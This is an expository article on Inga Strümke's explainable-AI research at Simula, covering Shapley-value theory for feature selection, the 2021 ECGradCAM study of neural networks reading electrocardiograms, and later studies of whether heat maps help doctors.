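# Inga Strümke's research on explainable AI for medical data at Simula

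## Strümke's post at Simula and the methods she worked with

Inga Strümke is a Norwegian physicist and AI researcher who worked in the early 2020s at Simula Research Laboratory, a state-owned research company in Oslo. Much of her work there concerned explainable AI (XAI), methods meant to show why a model gave a particular output or how it works in general. She and colleagues at Simula and in medicine applied these methods to medical data, including electrocardiograms, which record the heart's electrical activity. She also published theory on one of the methods, the Shapley value, with Daniel Fryer and Hien Nguyen, two researchers in Australia.

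### Career and affiliation

Strümke came to medical data from particle physics. According to her publisher's biography, SAP Press' *Inga Strümke*, she studied theoretical physics to master's level at NTNU, the Norwegian University of Science and Technology, and took her doctorate in Bergen. Her 2019 dissertation, included in the publication list NTNU's *Inga Strumke*, applied machine learning to the search for physics beyond the Standard Model, the accepted theory of elementary particles. She then joined the consultancy PwC as a manager for machine learning and responsible use of AI, according to her speaker biography, Oslo Big Data Day's *Inga Strümke*. The same biography mentions talks on interpreting machine learning output as probabilities and on the uncertainty of that output, questions close to those she later took up at Simula.

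Strümke was at Simula in February 2021 and probably already in 2020, but neither her papers nor the biography cited here gives a start or end date or supports calling her a postdoc. *Explaining the data or explaining a model?* (Fryer, Strümke and Nguyen, 2020) lists her affiliation as Simula Research Laboratory and gives her Simula e-mail address. The February 2021 preprint of *Shapley values for feature selection* (2021) lists "SimulaMet, Simula Research Laboratory" instead. Simula owns 51% of SimulaMet, a centre for digital engineering, and Oslo Metropolitan University owns 49%, according to Simula's *2021 annual report* (2023). An undated biography, Norway Summit's *Inga Strümke*, calls her a "part-time researcher" in Simula's Department of Holistic Systems, alongside a research post at NTNU's Norwegian Open AI Lab. The biography mentions an award from 2020, so it almost certainly dates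 from that year or later.

SAP Press now describes Strümke as an associate professor at NTNU. The Norwegian Computing Center, a research institute in Oslo, lists her as "Senior Research Scientist II" in its record of an interview with the broadcaster NRK, *Vil ha flere kvinner og mer mangfold i kunstig intelligens* (2026). In Norwegian academic titles, "II" usually marks a part-time second post. She has kept working on explainable AI for medicine. The dblp bibliography page *Inga Strümke* lists a 2025 paper, with Kimji Pellano as first author, on explaining models that detect cerebral palsy early.

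### Electrocardiograms and the black-box problem

An electrocardiogram (ECG) shows the heart's electrical activity as voltage over time. Electrodes on the chest and limbs pick up the signal, and the machine usually combines their readings into 12 leads, each a view of the heart from a different angle. In each heartbeat, the P wave appears when the upper chambers activate, the QRS complex when the lower chambers activate, and the T wave when the lower chambers recover. The tall peak inside the QRS complex is the R wave. Cardiologists read the heights, shapes and spacing of these waves. For example, a long gap between the P wave and the QRS complex suggests slow conduction, and a raised stretch between the QRS complex and the T wave can be a sign of a heart attack. Computers often condense a 10-second recording into a median beat, one representative heartbeat of about 1.2 seconds computed from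 all the beats.

A neural network receives the same recording as a table of numbers. Ten seconds on 12 leads, at 500 measurements per second, come to 60,000 voltages. A convolutional network, a common type for such signals, slides small filters along the trace and records where each one responds, producing feature maps. Further layers combine these maps into larger patterns, and a last layer turns the patterns into an output, such as the probability of a disease. During training, an algorithm adjusts the network's internal weights until its outputs fit many recordings with known answers. Nobody writes rules about P waves or T waves, and the trained network contains no such rules in readable form. This makes it a black box, meaning that people cannot readily understand how it arrives at its outputs.

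This matters because the doctor is responsible for the diagnosis. Suppose a network detects heart disease on an ECG that looks normal to the doctor. It may have picked up a sign too faint for the eye, or an accident of the training data. If the sickest patients in that data all came through one emergency ward that used one brand of machine, the brand's faint electrical signature would predict illness quite well. Testing the network on more patients from the same hospital wouldn't expose the mistake, because the same accident would help it there too. Doctors prescribe some drugs whose mechanism nobody fully understands because good trials support them, so opacity alone doesn't rule a tool out. But when the tool and clinical judgement disagree about a patient, opacity leaves the doctor little basis for deciding which is right.

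Attribution methods offer a partial remedy by scoring each part of the input for its importance to the model's output. For an ECG, software can draw the scores over the trace as a heat map, where a strongly coloured T wave means that the method gave it a high score. For a table of measurements such as age, blood pressure and cholesterol, each column gets a number. The Shapley value is one of the best-known ways to compute these numbers, and the one on which Strümke published theory.

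### Shapley values

The mathematician Lloyd Shapley proposed the value in 1953 for cooperative games, in which players form teams and each team earns a payoff. The problem is how to divide the payoff of the full team fairly. In statistics the players become variables, and the payoff $C(S)$ becomes some measure of how well the set of variables $S$ does, for instance how much of the variation in an outcome it explains. With $d$ variables in the full set $N$, the share of variable $i$ is

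$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(d-|S|-1)!}{d!}\,\bigl[C(S \cup \{i\}) - C(S)\bigr]$$

The square bracket is what $i$ adds to a group $S$ of the other variables. The fraction in front weights this by the probability that exactly the members of $S$ come before $i$ when all the variables are put in random order. The share is therefore the average of what $i$ adds over all possible orders.

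In an example with two variables, age alone explains 0.30 of the variation in some outcome, blood pressure alone explains 0.20, and both together explain 0.40. The separate figures add up to more than 0.40 because older people tend to have higher blood pressure, so the variables overlap. Age adds 0.30 when it comes first and 0.40 − 0.20 = 0.20 when it comes second, so its share is the average, 0.25. Blood pressure adds 0.20 when it comes first and 0.10 when it comes second, so its share is 0.15. The shares sum to 0.40, with the overlap split evenly between them.

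The meaning of a share depends entirely on the payoff that the formula divides. In the 2020 paper on this subject, Fryer and colleagues distinguished several uses of Shapley values that are all called "feature importance". Some Shapley values describe how one trained model reacts to its inputs, including those from SHAP, the most widely used software of this kind. Others describe how a type of model is affected by refitting it with and without each variable. Fryer and colleagues also proposed a kind that needs no model and measures how strongly the outcome depends on each variable in the data themselves.

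They used a simulated outcome to show why the choice of payoff matters. The outcome was a weighted sum of the squares of five independent variables, each spread evenly between −1 and 1. The usual measure of explained variation, $R^2$, detects only straight-line relationships, and for one variable with a strong effect on the outcome it was only 0.0043. A Shapley division of $R^2$ misses the same relationships because it only divides $R^2$ among the variables. The authors therefore replaced $R^2$ with measures such as the distance correlation, which is zero only if two quantities are statistically independent. The distinction in the paper's title also applies in medicine. A score that explains a model shows a doctor what the model used, but the score can be accurate even when the model is wrong about the disease.

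### Why fair shares are a poor guide to selection

Much of the Shapley value's appeal comes from four axioms, conditions that a fair division ought to meet:

- Efficiency: the shares add up to the payoff of the full set, $C(N)$.
- Null player: a variable that adds nothing to any group, so that $C(S \cup \{i\}) = C(S)$ for every $S$, gets zero.
- Symmetry: two variables that add the same amount to every group containing neither of them get equal shares.
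- Additivity, or linearity: if the payoff is the sum of two payoffs, each variable's share is the sum of its shares in the two.

Shapley proved that his formula is the only one that meets all four axioms, and the survey *The Shapley Value in Machine Learning* (2022) restates this theorem for modern uses. Researchers have taken it as a reason to use Shapley values for feature selection as well, which means deciding which variables to keep in a model. Fryer, Strümke and Nguyen questioned that inference in *Shapley Values for Feature Selection* (2021). The paper counts as Simula work because it gives Simula as Strümke's affiliation, and Simula lists the *IEEE Access* version among its publications.

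*Shapley values for feature selection* argues through small abstract games in which the axioms work against the aims of feature selection. In one game, three passengers share a taxi, and their shares of the fare are 1, 3 and 6. Fares of 3, 7 and 10 produce these shares if a shared ride costs as much as its longest trip. This is a reasonable way to split the bill, because passengers pay only for the parts of the ride they need. All three need the first 3 units, so each pays 1. Only the second and third need the next 4, so they pay 2 each. The third travels the last 3 units alone and pays for them.

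If the three passengers are variables and the fare is a score for predictive performance, the third variable alone scores 10, and so do all three together. Anyone who wants the smallest set that predicts well should keep only the third, because the other two add nothing to it. Yet those two receive 4 of the 10 units of credit, and the second receives half as much as the third. The null player axiom doesn't prevent this, because it assigns zero only to a variable that adds nothing to any group, and the first variable adds 3 to the empty group. A fair division of credit has to count that contribution, but it is irrelevant to choosing variables for a model that will include the third anyway.

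Symmetry can do more harm when two variables carry the same information, as age and year of birth do. If year of birth is added to the example with age and blood pressure, age adds 0.30 when it comes first, 0.20 when only blood pressure came before it, and nothing once year of birth is in. Its average over the six possible orders falls from 0.25 to 0.133. Year of birth gets the same value under symmetry, and blood pressure falls from 0.15 to 0.133. All three variables now look equally important, so a researcher who can keep only two might pick age and year of birth, which gives a model that explains 0.30 when 0.40 was available. Medical records are full of near-duplicates like this, such as weight and body mass index, or repeated readings of one blood test.

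Toy games prove that the failure can happen but give little evidence of how often it does. Fryer, Strümke and Nguyen also ran simulations with several versions of the Shapley value, including SHAP and SAGE, a relative of SHAP that scores variables over a whole dataset. They concluded that the axioms guarantee a fair division of credit, but that the user has to establish separately whether a fair division serves the purpose at hand. They warned of "magical thinking" in this use of Shapley values.

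Statisticians have since reached similar conclusions. Verdinelli and Wasserman, in *Feature Importance* (2023), doubted that axioms for the importance of a variable should refer to all possible submodels, and saw no reason to expect importance to be additive when variables interact. They also asked what a Shapley value of, say, 7.2 means. The same question arises in the first example above, where age's share of 0.25 is the average of what age explains alone (0.30) and what the model loses without it (0.20), and corresponds to nothing that anyone could measure directly. *A Principled Approach for Defining and Comparing Variable Importance Measures* (2025) adds that Shapley values can give weight to irrelevant variables, which undermines their use in variable selection and scientific discovery.

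### Shapley values as explanations of a single prediction

Shapley values became popular in XAI as a way to explain why a model gave one particular output. *The Inadequacy of Shapley Values for Explainability* (Huang and Marques-Silva, 2023) argues that they can fail at this task too. One of its examples is a classifier with three inputs, each either 0 or 1. If the first input is 1, the classifier returns the second; if the first is 0, it returns the third. When the inputs are 1, 0 and 1, the output is 0. The first two inputs guarantee that output, so the third plays no part in it.

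The payoff is the classifier's average output when some inputs are known and the rest could be anything. With nothing known, the average is 0.5. The shares are −0.25 for the first input, −0.375 for the second and +0.125 for the third, which add up to the drop from 0.5 to 0. The third input gets credit even though it is irrelevant to this prediction, because learning that it is 1 raises the average when the first input is unknown. If no other input is known either, the average rises from 0.5 to 0.75. Similarly, a hospital model might use potassium only for patients who don't take a certain drug, but the explanation for a patient who does take it could still point to potassium.

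Huang and Marques-Silva also found that an input that matters can get a score of zero, and they reported that such failures were not rare. Their analysis covers yes-or-no inputs with all combinations equally likely, which is very different from patient data. The overview *Logic-Based Explainability* (2024) extends the problem to regression models, which predict a number, and describes proposed fixes that tie the scores to sets of inputs sufficient for the prediction.

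*Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (2020) raises an older objection, about models whose inputs interact. Suppose a model multiplies two independent inputs that each average zero. If the inputs are 0.1 and 10, the output is 1 and each input gets a share of 0.5. Any other pair with the same product would get the same shares, so the individual values can't be worked out from them.

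The third input's 0.125 is defensible, because it correctly measures how the average output moves as the inputs become known in random order. Fryer and colleagues mentioned that this can help detect discrimination by algorithms and explain individual credit decisions. In one of their simulated tests, SHAP also did well where a popular built-in importance score did not. But readers go wrong if they take the number to show which inputs the model needed for a particular patient, and a doctor with a patient waiting is rather likely to read it that way.

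Computing time is a further obstacle, and probably the decisive one for ECGs. The exact formula for Shapley values runs over every subset of the variables. A computer can easily handle the 1,024 subsets of ten variables, but no computer could go through all the subsets of the 60,000 voltages in a 10-second ECG. Software therefore approximates the values, and when Huang and Marques-Silva compared SHAP with exact values on small problems, the two almost never ranked the inputs in the same order. Treating each wave as a single variable would reduce the number of subsets, but somebody would first have to decide which parts of the heartbeat belong together. ECGradCAM, the heat-map method of the 2021 ECG study that Strümke coauthored, computes its scores from the network's feature maps and so avoids the subsets.

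## The 2021 study of neural networks that read electrocardiograms

*Explaining deep neural networks for knowledge discovery in electrocardiogram analysis* (Hicks, Isaksen and colleagues, 2021) introduced ECGradCAM, a method that draws heat maps of the parts of the heartbeat a neural network relies on. The researchers applied it to networks they had trained to take standard measurements from ECGs and to predict a person's sex. They hoped such maps could show doctors something new about the heart, which is the "knowledge discovery" in the title.

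Strümke is the eighth of the paper's 17 authors and is listed under SimulaMet. According to the contribution statement, Steven Hicks, Jonas Isaksen, Vajira Thambawita, Michael Riegler and Jørgen Kanters conceived the experiments and analysed the results, and Hicks, Isaksen and Kanters ran the experiments. Strümke's only listed contribution is reviewing the manuscript, which all 17 authors did.

### The recordings and the networks

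The ECGs came from two Danish population studies. The group trained the networks on 8,939 adults from Næstved and tested them on 6,667 people from Glostrup. Both studies had recruited at random from the general population, so clear abnormalities were uncommon. Only 1.6% of the test group had a QRS complex of 120 ms or longer, a sign that the electrical signal spreads too slowly through the heart's lower chambers. Hicks and colleagues report that the networks did only slightly worse on people with such delays or with flattened T waves.

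The second population tests whether the results carry over to new people, but not to new equipment, because the same GE Healthcare software processed both sets of ECGs. That software also centres every median beat in the same way, so a network could have learned each wave's approximate position instead of locating the wave in each beat. To prevent this, the group shifted each median beat by a random amount of up to 40 ms in either direction.

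Each network had a single number as its output. Seven of these numbers were standard measurements:

- the PR interval, from the start of the P wave to the start of the QRS complex
- the QRS duration
- the QT interval, from the start of the QRS complex to the end of the T wave
- the heart rate
- the heights of the R wave and the T wave
- the J-point elevation, which is the voltage where the QRS complex ends.

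The group trained networks for all seven on median beats and again on full 10-second recordings. It also trained a network to classify sex.

All the networks have the same design, with about 1.65 million adjustable weights. Each has two initial layers followed by eight residual modules of two convolutional layers each. A residual module adds its result to its input, which makes deep networks easier to train. The filters in these modules are unusually long. Each covers 50 consecutive values, or at least a tenth of a second, so that one filter can span both the P wave and the QRS complex. After 16 such layers, a single point in the last feature maps can depend on nearly the whole median beat. A red spot on a heat map marks where the last layer responded, but the information behind that response may come from elsewhere in the beat.

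### How Grad-CAM builds a heat map

Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016), in *Grad-CAM*, developed the method for networks that process images. They applied it to the last convolutional layer, whose feature maps register complex patterns but still preserve their positions. For an ECG, suppose that the last layer has feature maps $A^1, A^2, \dots$, each with one value for each of $T$ points in time, and that the network computes its output $y$ from them. Grad-CAM first gives each map a weight:

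$$\alpha_k = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\frac{\partial y}{\partial A^k_t}$$

The derivative is the rate at which the output would rise if the value of map $k$ at time $t$ rose slightly, and the weight is the average of this rate over all time points. The method then adds up the weighted maps and sets negative values to zero:

$$L_t = \max\Bigl(0,\ \sum_k \alpha_k A^k_t\Bigr)$$

If two feature maps with four time points each are (0, 4, 2, 0) and (1, 0, 0, 3), and their weights are 0.5 and −0.2, the weighted maps are (0, 2, 1, 0) and (−0.2, 0, 0, −0.6). These add up to (−0.2, 2, 1, −0.6), and setting the negative values to zero gives the heat map (0, 2, 1, 0). Software stretches this to the length of the ECG and colours it, so the second quarter of the trace would be red, the third paler, and the rest blue.

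The 2021 networks average each of the last feature maps over time and compute the output as a weighted sum of these averages. Selvaraju and colleagues showed that for networks built this way, Grad-CAM reduces to an older method called CAM, which uses the network's own output weights. In the example, the two maps average 1.5 and 1, so the output is 0.5 × 1.5 − 0.2 × 1 = 0.55. The Grad-CAM map's values, −0.2, 2, 1 and −0.6, also average 0.55. Before Grad-CAM removes the negative values, the map therefore shows exactly what each point in the last layer contributed. The step from the last layer back to the ECG is less reliable.

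Dropping the negative values can also mislead. Selvaraju and colleagues did it because negative regions in a photograph probably belong to another category, such as a dog when the map is meant to explain the label "cat". A measurement in milliseconds has no competing category, and parts of the trace that lower the estimate can matter as much as parts that raise it. The clipped map leaves the parts that lower it blue. Hicks and colleagues don't state whether they kept this step for their measurements.

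The change the researchers describe is that ECGradCAM produces a heat map for each of the 12 leads and averages them. They don't explain how the method separates the leads, although filters for this kind of signal usually read all the leads at once. They argue that the average gives a more detailed and accurate picture, but it also hides which lead mattered. The networks for wave heights had to predict the height in V5, a chest lead, and an averaged map can't show whether they used that lead.

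### Measuring the heartbeat

On the 6,667 test ECGs, the networks' outputs were close to the reference values. The table shows the mean absolute error, which is the average size of the gap between output and reference. Its first column gives the error from always guessing the average.

| Measurement | Guessing the average | Network, median beat | Network, 10 seconds |
|---|---|---|---|
| QT interval (ms) | 21.7 | 3.13 | 3.62 |
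| PR interval (ms) | 17.6 | 2.73 | 3.58 |
| QRS duration (ms) | 9.0 | 2.58 | 3.39 |
| Heart rate (beats per minute) | 8.6 | 1.57 | 0.18 |
| R-wave height (µV) | 413 | 8.30 | 17.4 |
| T-wave height (µV) | 129 | 5.80 | 9.40 |
| J-point elevation (µV) | 22.2 | 5.77 | 7.90 |

The recordings have one voltage every 2 ms, so the errors for intervals are one or two samples long. It is odd that the network could estimate heart rate from the median beat, because a single beat contains no gap between beats to measure. The network may have used the QT interval, which shortens as the heart speeds up. The error from the median beat is almost nine times as large as the error from 10 seconds of recording, though Hicks and colleagues call the median-beat estimate only slightly worse.

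The heat maps mostly highlighted what a cardiologist would expect. For the QRS duration they marked the QRS complex, for the QT interval the start of the QRS complex and the end of the T wave, and for wave heights the peak of the wave being measured. But the maps for the PR interval also highlighted the T wave, which comes after that interval. Hicks and colleagues suggested that the network has to process the whole beat before it can locate the interval, and noted that earlier layers highlighted the T wave more strongly. They may be right, but comparing the maps with expectations is a weak test of the method if expected highlights count as confirmation and unexpected ones only lead to an extra hypothesis.

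In wave blanking, a more independent check, the group replaced the P wave, the QRS complex or the T wave of each median beat with a straight line and ran the same networks again without retraining. The next table shows the errors, with the accuracy of sex predictions in the last row.

| Output | Nothing blanked | P wave blanked | QRS complex blanked | T wave blanked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| QT interval (ms) | 3.13 | 3.20 | 31.76 | 47.35 |
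| PR interval (ms) | 2.73 | 32.95 | 40.55 | 3.84 |
| QRS duration (ms) | 2.58 | 3.99 | 40.55 | 3.50 |
| R-wave height (µV) | 8.35 | 8.64 | 927.38 | 10.48 |
| T-wave height (µV) | 5.80 | 6.13 | 8.70 | 339.04 |
| Sex (accuracy) | 88.8% | 87.5% | 62.4% | 79.8% |

The result for T-wave height is convincing. When a flat line replaces the T wave, a network that measures T-wave height should return about zero, so its error should be about the height of the missing wave. The error was 339 µV, and the median height in this group was 327 µV. The result for the PR interval gives the heat maps less support. They highlighted the T wave, but blanking it raised the error by only about 1 ms, so that region made little difference to the output.

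The large errors for intervals are harder to interpret. If blanking only removed information, a well-trained network would predict something close to the average, and the error for QRS duration would rise to about 9 ms. It rose to 40.55 ms. Much of that increase must reflect how the network responds to an unnatural trace unlike any in its training data. The PR interval has the same error with the QRS complex blanked, and the same standard deviation of 5.88, which looks like a copying error. Still, the overall pattern is clear enough to show that the networks depended on the relevant waves.

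### The comparison with two cardiologists

Two experienced cardiologists measured 20 randomly chosen test ECGs by hand. Some doctors consistently measure intervals shorter or longer than others, so the group subtracted each reader's average deviation before computing the errors. For the QT interval, the network's error was 3.7 ms, against 15.8 and 9.2 ms for the doctors. For the QRS duration it was 3.0 ms against 11.9 and 8.2 ms, and for the PR interval 4.7 ms against 8.0 and 9.0 ms. The doctors' mean errors in the paper's table are therefore 1.7 to 4.3 times the network's, a smaller gap than Hicks and colleagues describe. They write that the doctors' errors were around 15–20 ms and four to five times the network's.

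The source of the reference values is a bigger problem for the claim that the network outperformed the doctors "by a large margin". The values came from 12SL, GE Healthcare's commercial program for ECG analysis, and the networks had been trained to reproduce 12SL's output on thousands of other ECGs. An "error" in this comparison is therefore a disagreement with 12SL. If 12SL placed the end of the T wave 10 ms too late whenever the wave was flat, a network that had learned to do the same would get a perfect score, while a doctor who found the true end would get an error of 10 ms. Subtracting the doctor's average deviation wouldn't correct for this, because the mistake would affect only some of the ECGs.

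The comparison therefore shows that the network agrees with 12SL more closely than two cardiologists do. The network might also be more accurate than they are, but showing that would require an independent reference, such as measurements agreed on by a panel of experts. The finding that the doctors were inconsistent doesn't depend on 12SL, because each doctor measured the ECGs twice. The two sets of QT measurements had a correlation of 0.89 for one doctor and only 0.49 for the other, where 1 would be perfect.

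A hospital that already runs 12SL would gain little from a network that imitates it. The measurements are more useful for testing the heat maps, because a QT interval has a known start and end in the heartbeat, whereas sex prediction has no known correct region to check a heat map against.

### Predicting sex

On average, women have a longer QT interval, a faster heart rate and a shorter QRS complex than men, but the ranges overlap so much that cardiologists can't confidently tell a person's sex from an ECG. The network identified sex with 88.8% accuracy on the test group. The paper's conclusion gives the accuracy as "over 90%", which is inconsistent with its own table, and the preprint has the same mismatch.

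Hicks and colleagues show heat maps for eight ECGs. The maps highlight the QRS complex, especially the downslope of the R wave, where the voltage falls from its peak. They present this as a new insight into how men's and women's hearts differ. In the January 2021 preprint, they called the downslope "the most important feature" for determining sex, but they softened this to "a crucial feature" in the published version.

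Hicks and colleagues offer the blanking results as confirmation. Accuracy fell to 62.4% without the QRS complex, not far above the 51.2% from always answering "female". But blanking the complex removes the height of the R wave, the depth of the S wave (the dip after it), the QRS duration and the starting point of the QT interval, along with the downslope, so the test can't isolate the effect of any one of them. To isolate the downslope, the group would have had to alter it alone and compare the effect with that of equally small changes elsewhere. Blanking the T wave also lowered accuracy by 9 percentage points, about a third as much as blanking the QRS complex. Hicks and colleagues describe this influence as minor, but it suggests that the network also used the T wave or the QT interval.

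Hicks and colleagues also checked the finding with a logistic regression, a simple model that adds up weighted inputs and converts the sum into a probability. With QRS duration as its only input, it was right for 69% of people. Adding the heights and timing of the R and S waves raised this to 73%. The network reached 89%, so the added inputs closed 4 points of a 20-point gap. Even that gain may not come from the slope, and could come from the heights alone. A slope is a fall in voltage divided by the time it takes, and this model can't divide one input by another. Hicks and colleagues acknowledged that the network probably used other information too, or that only part of the downslope matters.

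Barthels, Gruwez and colleagues (2024) found a different pattern in *Prediction of Sex From a 12-lead ECG Using Deep Learning*. Their network, trained on patients from a Belgian hospital, also reached 89% accuracy. Their heat maps, made with a different attribution method, highlighted the P wave and the ST segment, the stretch between the QRS complex and the T wave. The network also did worse in patients with atrial fibrillation or flutter, who lack normal P waves, although these patients differ from others in other ways too. In the Danish data, blanking the P wave had lowered accuracy by barely 1 percentage point.

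The two networks had different designs and training data, so they may have learned different cues. Alternatively, at least one set of heat maps may be misleading. Barthels and colleagues cautioned that it is hard to know whether such an explanation is correct. The maps can also change when researchers retrain the same design on the same data. In *Signal or noise?*, Arends, van Amsterdam and colleagues (2026) compared 12 methods and found that the consistency of maps across retrained networks varied most for Grad-CAM.

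The case for discovery is therefore weak. The 2021 experiments give good evidence that the QRS complex contained much of the information the network used to predict sex. The role of the downslope is a reasonable hypothesis drawn from heat maps, but neither of the group's checks isolated the downslope.

### The argument against black-box decisions

Hicks and colleagues consider a black-box approach unacceptable in medicine because doctors are accountable for their diagnoses. They conclude that high-risk decisions based on one are "irresponsible and could potentially have fatal consequences". Strümke is a coauthor, but the contribution statement doesn't record who wrote this argument. The group expected explanations to prevent errors, produce new medical knowledge and help assign legal responsibility when a model is wrong.

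Their main example is a network for chest X-rays that distinguished lung cancer from pneumonia by using labels in the image that revealed the referring department. It failed on X-rays without such labels. They argue that an explanation would easily have exposed the mistake, which is plausible here because a heat map with a red label and blue lungs is obviously wrong. On an ECG, however, a mistake may not be confined to one place. The electrical signature of a particular machine runs through the whole trace, so the heat map of a network that exploited it could still be red over the QRS complex and look sensible.

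In another of their examples, a network that has learned the PR interval only from normal rhythms receives an ECG with ventricular tachycardia, a fast rhythm that starts in the lower chambers and usually has no normal PR interval. The network would still return a number, and the heat map might still highlight some part of the beat. A warning that this ECG is unlike the training data would probably help the doctor more. Hicks and colleagues mention that doctors would want estimates of uncertainty, but their networks return only a single value.

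The study also did not test whether explanations prevent mistakes in practice. The two cardiologists measured their 20 ECGs by hand, and no doctors used heat maps to decide when to trust a network.

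## Whether the heat maps help doctors and reflect the model

A heat map can fail because it teaches doctors nothing or because it doesn't show what the network relies on. If a network had only learned to recognise one ward's ECG machine, a map that marked the ST segment in red would look sensible to a cardiologist but be wrong, and an accurate map would mean nothing to a doctor. Doctors' opinions therefore can't establish that a map is accurate, and computer tests can't establish that it helps anyone.

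### Two physicians and 919 heat maps

In *Usefulness of Heat Map Explanations for Deep-Learning-Based Electrocardiogram Analysis* (2023), Storås, Andersen and colleagues asked doctors whether the heat maps were useful. Andrea Storås was then a doctoral student at SimulaMet, and Strümke, by then at NTNU, was the ninth of the paper's 11 authors. Earlier results were mixed. Heat maps in radiology and eye medicine had not highlighted what doctors considered relevant, whereas the 2021 study had reported a new finding about the R wave.

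The group took a network that had learned to tell real ECGs from computer-generated ones and retrained it to predict sex, using 5,000 ECGs from PTB-XL, a public collection recorded between 1989 and 1996. The network classified 74% of 2,203 test ECGs correctly, while always answering "male" would have been correct for 52%. Its accuracy was 80% on normal ECGs and 71% on those showing a heart attack. The researchers made Grad-CAM heat maps for 919 correctly classified ECGs from these two groups.

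Two practising physicians, one in the United Kingdom and one in Denmark, commented on the maps in recorded interviews. Without knowing the person's sex, each also assessed 15 maps of normal ECGs, chosen because the network was most certain about them. They then agreed on a joint verdict. Neither found any ECG feature that the red areas consistently matched. They had expected red at the same point in every heartbeat, because doctors read each QRS complex separately, but the maps mostly marked different parts of different beats. Their confidence in the network fell after they saw the maps.

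Storås and her coauthors offered several explanations. The network processed 10-second recordings, so its attention may have been spread over many beats, and they suggested that median beats would give clearer maps. Resolution was also low. The last convolutional layer had only five points, one for every two seconds, which is longer than most heartbeats, so the researchers used the layer before it. The physicians suspected the old, sometimes noisy recordings, but the researchers thought this unlikely to be the main cause because other networks had reached more than 84% accuracy on the same collection, and they blamed the explanation method instead.

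That comparison also counts against the network. If others reached 84%, a network with 74% had missed much of the available information, and its maps may have been scattered because it relied on scattered cues. The researchers didn't repeat the wave blanking of 2021, which might have shown whether it did. If so, the maps helped the physicians by giving them good reason to trust the network less.

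The colours raise a similar doubt. Of the women's maps, 93.3% were almost entirely dark blue, against 60% of the men's. The physicians guessed that the network had learned male patterns and classified an ECG as female when it found none. But Grad-CAM could produce the same difference by itself. The network's output was a single probability, near 0 for one sex and near 1 for the other, and Grad-CAM usually discards whatever lowers the output. If values near 0 meant female, the map of a clearly female ECG could be entirely blue even though the network had used much of the ECG. This wouldn't explain why most of the men's maps were dark too.

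The study is small, with two physicians, one network and one attribution method. The physicians' experience was in general practice, internal medicine, diabetes and endocrinology, and the paper doesn't describe either as a cardiologist. Storås and colleagues believe the result extends to diagnosis, but sex is an unusual test. Doctors can't read it from an ECG, so they don't know where to look, as they would for a heart attack. Even for heart attacks, the benefit seems modest. Arends and colleagues cite a study in which clinicians rated heat maps for one type of heart attack 0.66 on average, on a scale from −3 to +3.

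### What doctors prefer, and why

In a larger study, *Visual explanations for polyp detection* (2024), Hicks, Storås and colleagues surveyed medical professionals about a network that detects polyps, growths that can turn into cancer, in pictures of the bowel. Doctors can see in these pictures what the network is supposed to find. Strümke is the last of the paper's nine authors. The survey ran from September 2021 to February 2022 and drew 57 responses. The researchers used 54 of them, from eight countries.

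Participants saw ten images, each with the network's answer and two explanations, a Grad-CAM heat map and a SHAP image. SHAP divided the image into patches and coloured each according to whether it supported or opposed the answer. The network's answer was right with high confidence for seven images, right with low confidence for one and wrong with high confidence for two. For each image, participants chose the more helpful explanation, and at the end they said which kind would be useful in clinical practice.

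| Useful in clinical practice | Participants |
|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 30 |
| Both | 14 |
| Either one | 4 |
| SHAP | 3 |
| Neither | 3 |

Most also preferred having an explanation to having none. One objected that there is no time to check explanations during a colonoscopy.

Hicks and colleagues report an agreement of 0.794 on one measure, which they call fair, and 0.049 on another, which they call poor. These results are consistent, because 0.794 is the reliability of the average of all 54 participants, and the same measure gives only 0.067 for a single participant. Individuals hardly agreed on which images suited which method. This doesn't contradict the overall preference for Grad-CAM, since such figures can be close to zero even when nearly everyone prefers Grad-CAM on every image.

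In written comments, people who liked Grad-CAM called it intuitive, and one explained that "the red part is mostly in the same spot as the lesion". That participant was praising Grad-CAM for finding the polyp, which is the network's job. An explanation should show why the network gave its answer, including when the answer is wrong. One participant wanted SHAP's colours reversed so that red would mean disease, although the colours show support for the network's answer, not disease. The researchers concluded that people may have preferred Grad-CAM for superficial reasons and that doctors need training to use such explanations. But one participant did use a heat map properly, noticing that the red area missed the polyp and doubting that the program had really found it.

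The survey measured opinions, and people interested in AI may have been more likely to respond. It included two wrong answers from the network but didn't test whether the explanations helped anyone spot them, so it can't show that Grad-CAM helps doctors use a network more safely.

### Transparency of the whole system

The two physicians who saw the ECG maps also asked how certain the network was and what data it had learned from. Storås incorporated these questions into her doctoral thesis, which she defended at Oslo Metropolitan University in spring 2024. OsloMet lists Strümke as one of three co-supervisors. Strümke had also coauthored the project plan, *Research proposal* (2022), with Storås and other colleagues. It still lists her affiliation as SimulaMet.

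Storås (2024) argues in *Å gjøre kunstig intelligens til mer enn en svart boks* ("Making artificial intelligence more than a black box"), a Norwegian summary of the thesis, that the whole system should be transparent. She divides it into six components: the medical data, their preparation, the model, the explanations of its outputs, the evaluation, and the users' needs and feedback. She says developers should describe each component well enough for users to understand it, for example by opening the training data to inspection and reporting several measures of performance.

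This could catch mistakes that heat maps miss, because a plain description of the data would show that the sickest patients all came from one ward. The thesis drew on work in seven medical fields, from dry eyes to kidney transplants, but the proposal is based on what doctors asked for. The summary describes no trial in which doctors made better decisions with all this information.

### Testing the maps against the network

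*Evaluating gradient-based explanation methods for neural network ECG analysis using heatmaps* (Storås, Mæland and colleagues, 2025; online 2024) compared medical experts' judgments of heat maps with a computer test. Strümke is not among its ten authors. The researchers trained a network to measure intervals and wave heights, as in 2021, and applied nine attribution methods, including Grad-CAM. The experts judged the maps by eye, while the test disturbed parts of the ECG to see how the output changed. No method was best throughout, though some were clearly worse than others, and the experts often disagreed with the test.

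The researchers recommend using several methods and working closely with doctors. In her thesis summary, Storås goes further and calls for automated tests that reflect users' preferences. Such tests are reasonable for choosing colours and layout, but it would be a mistake to use them to judge whether a map reflects the model. They would favour maps that look the way doctors expect, and a map should show when the network relies on something unexpected.

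Arends and colleagues in Utrecht ran the largest test of the maps themselves. They used 873,710 median-beat ECGs, nearly all for training, and kept 1,351 from separate patients for the final test. They trained ten networks for each of nine diagnoses, 90 in all, and applied 12 attribution methods. The networks' average area under the curve was above 0.95 for every diagnosis. This measure is the probability that a network scores a random ECG with the diagnosis higher than one without it, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

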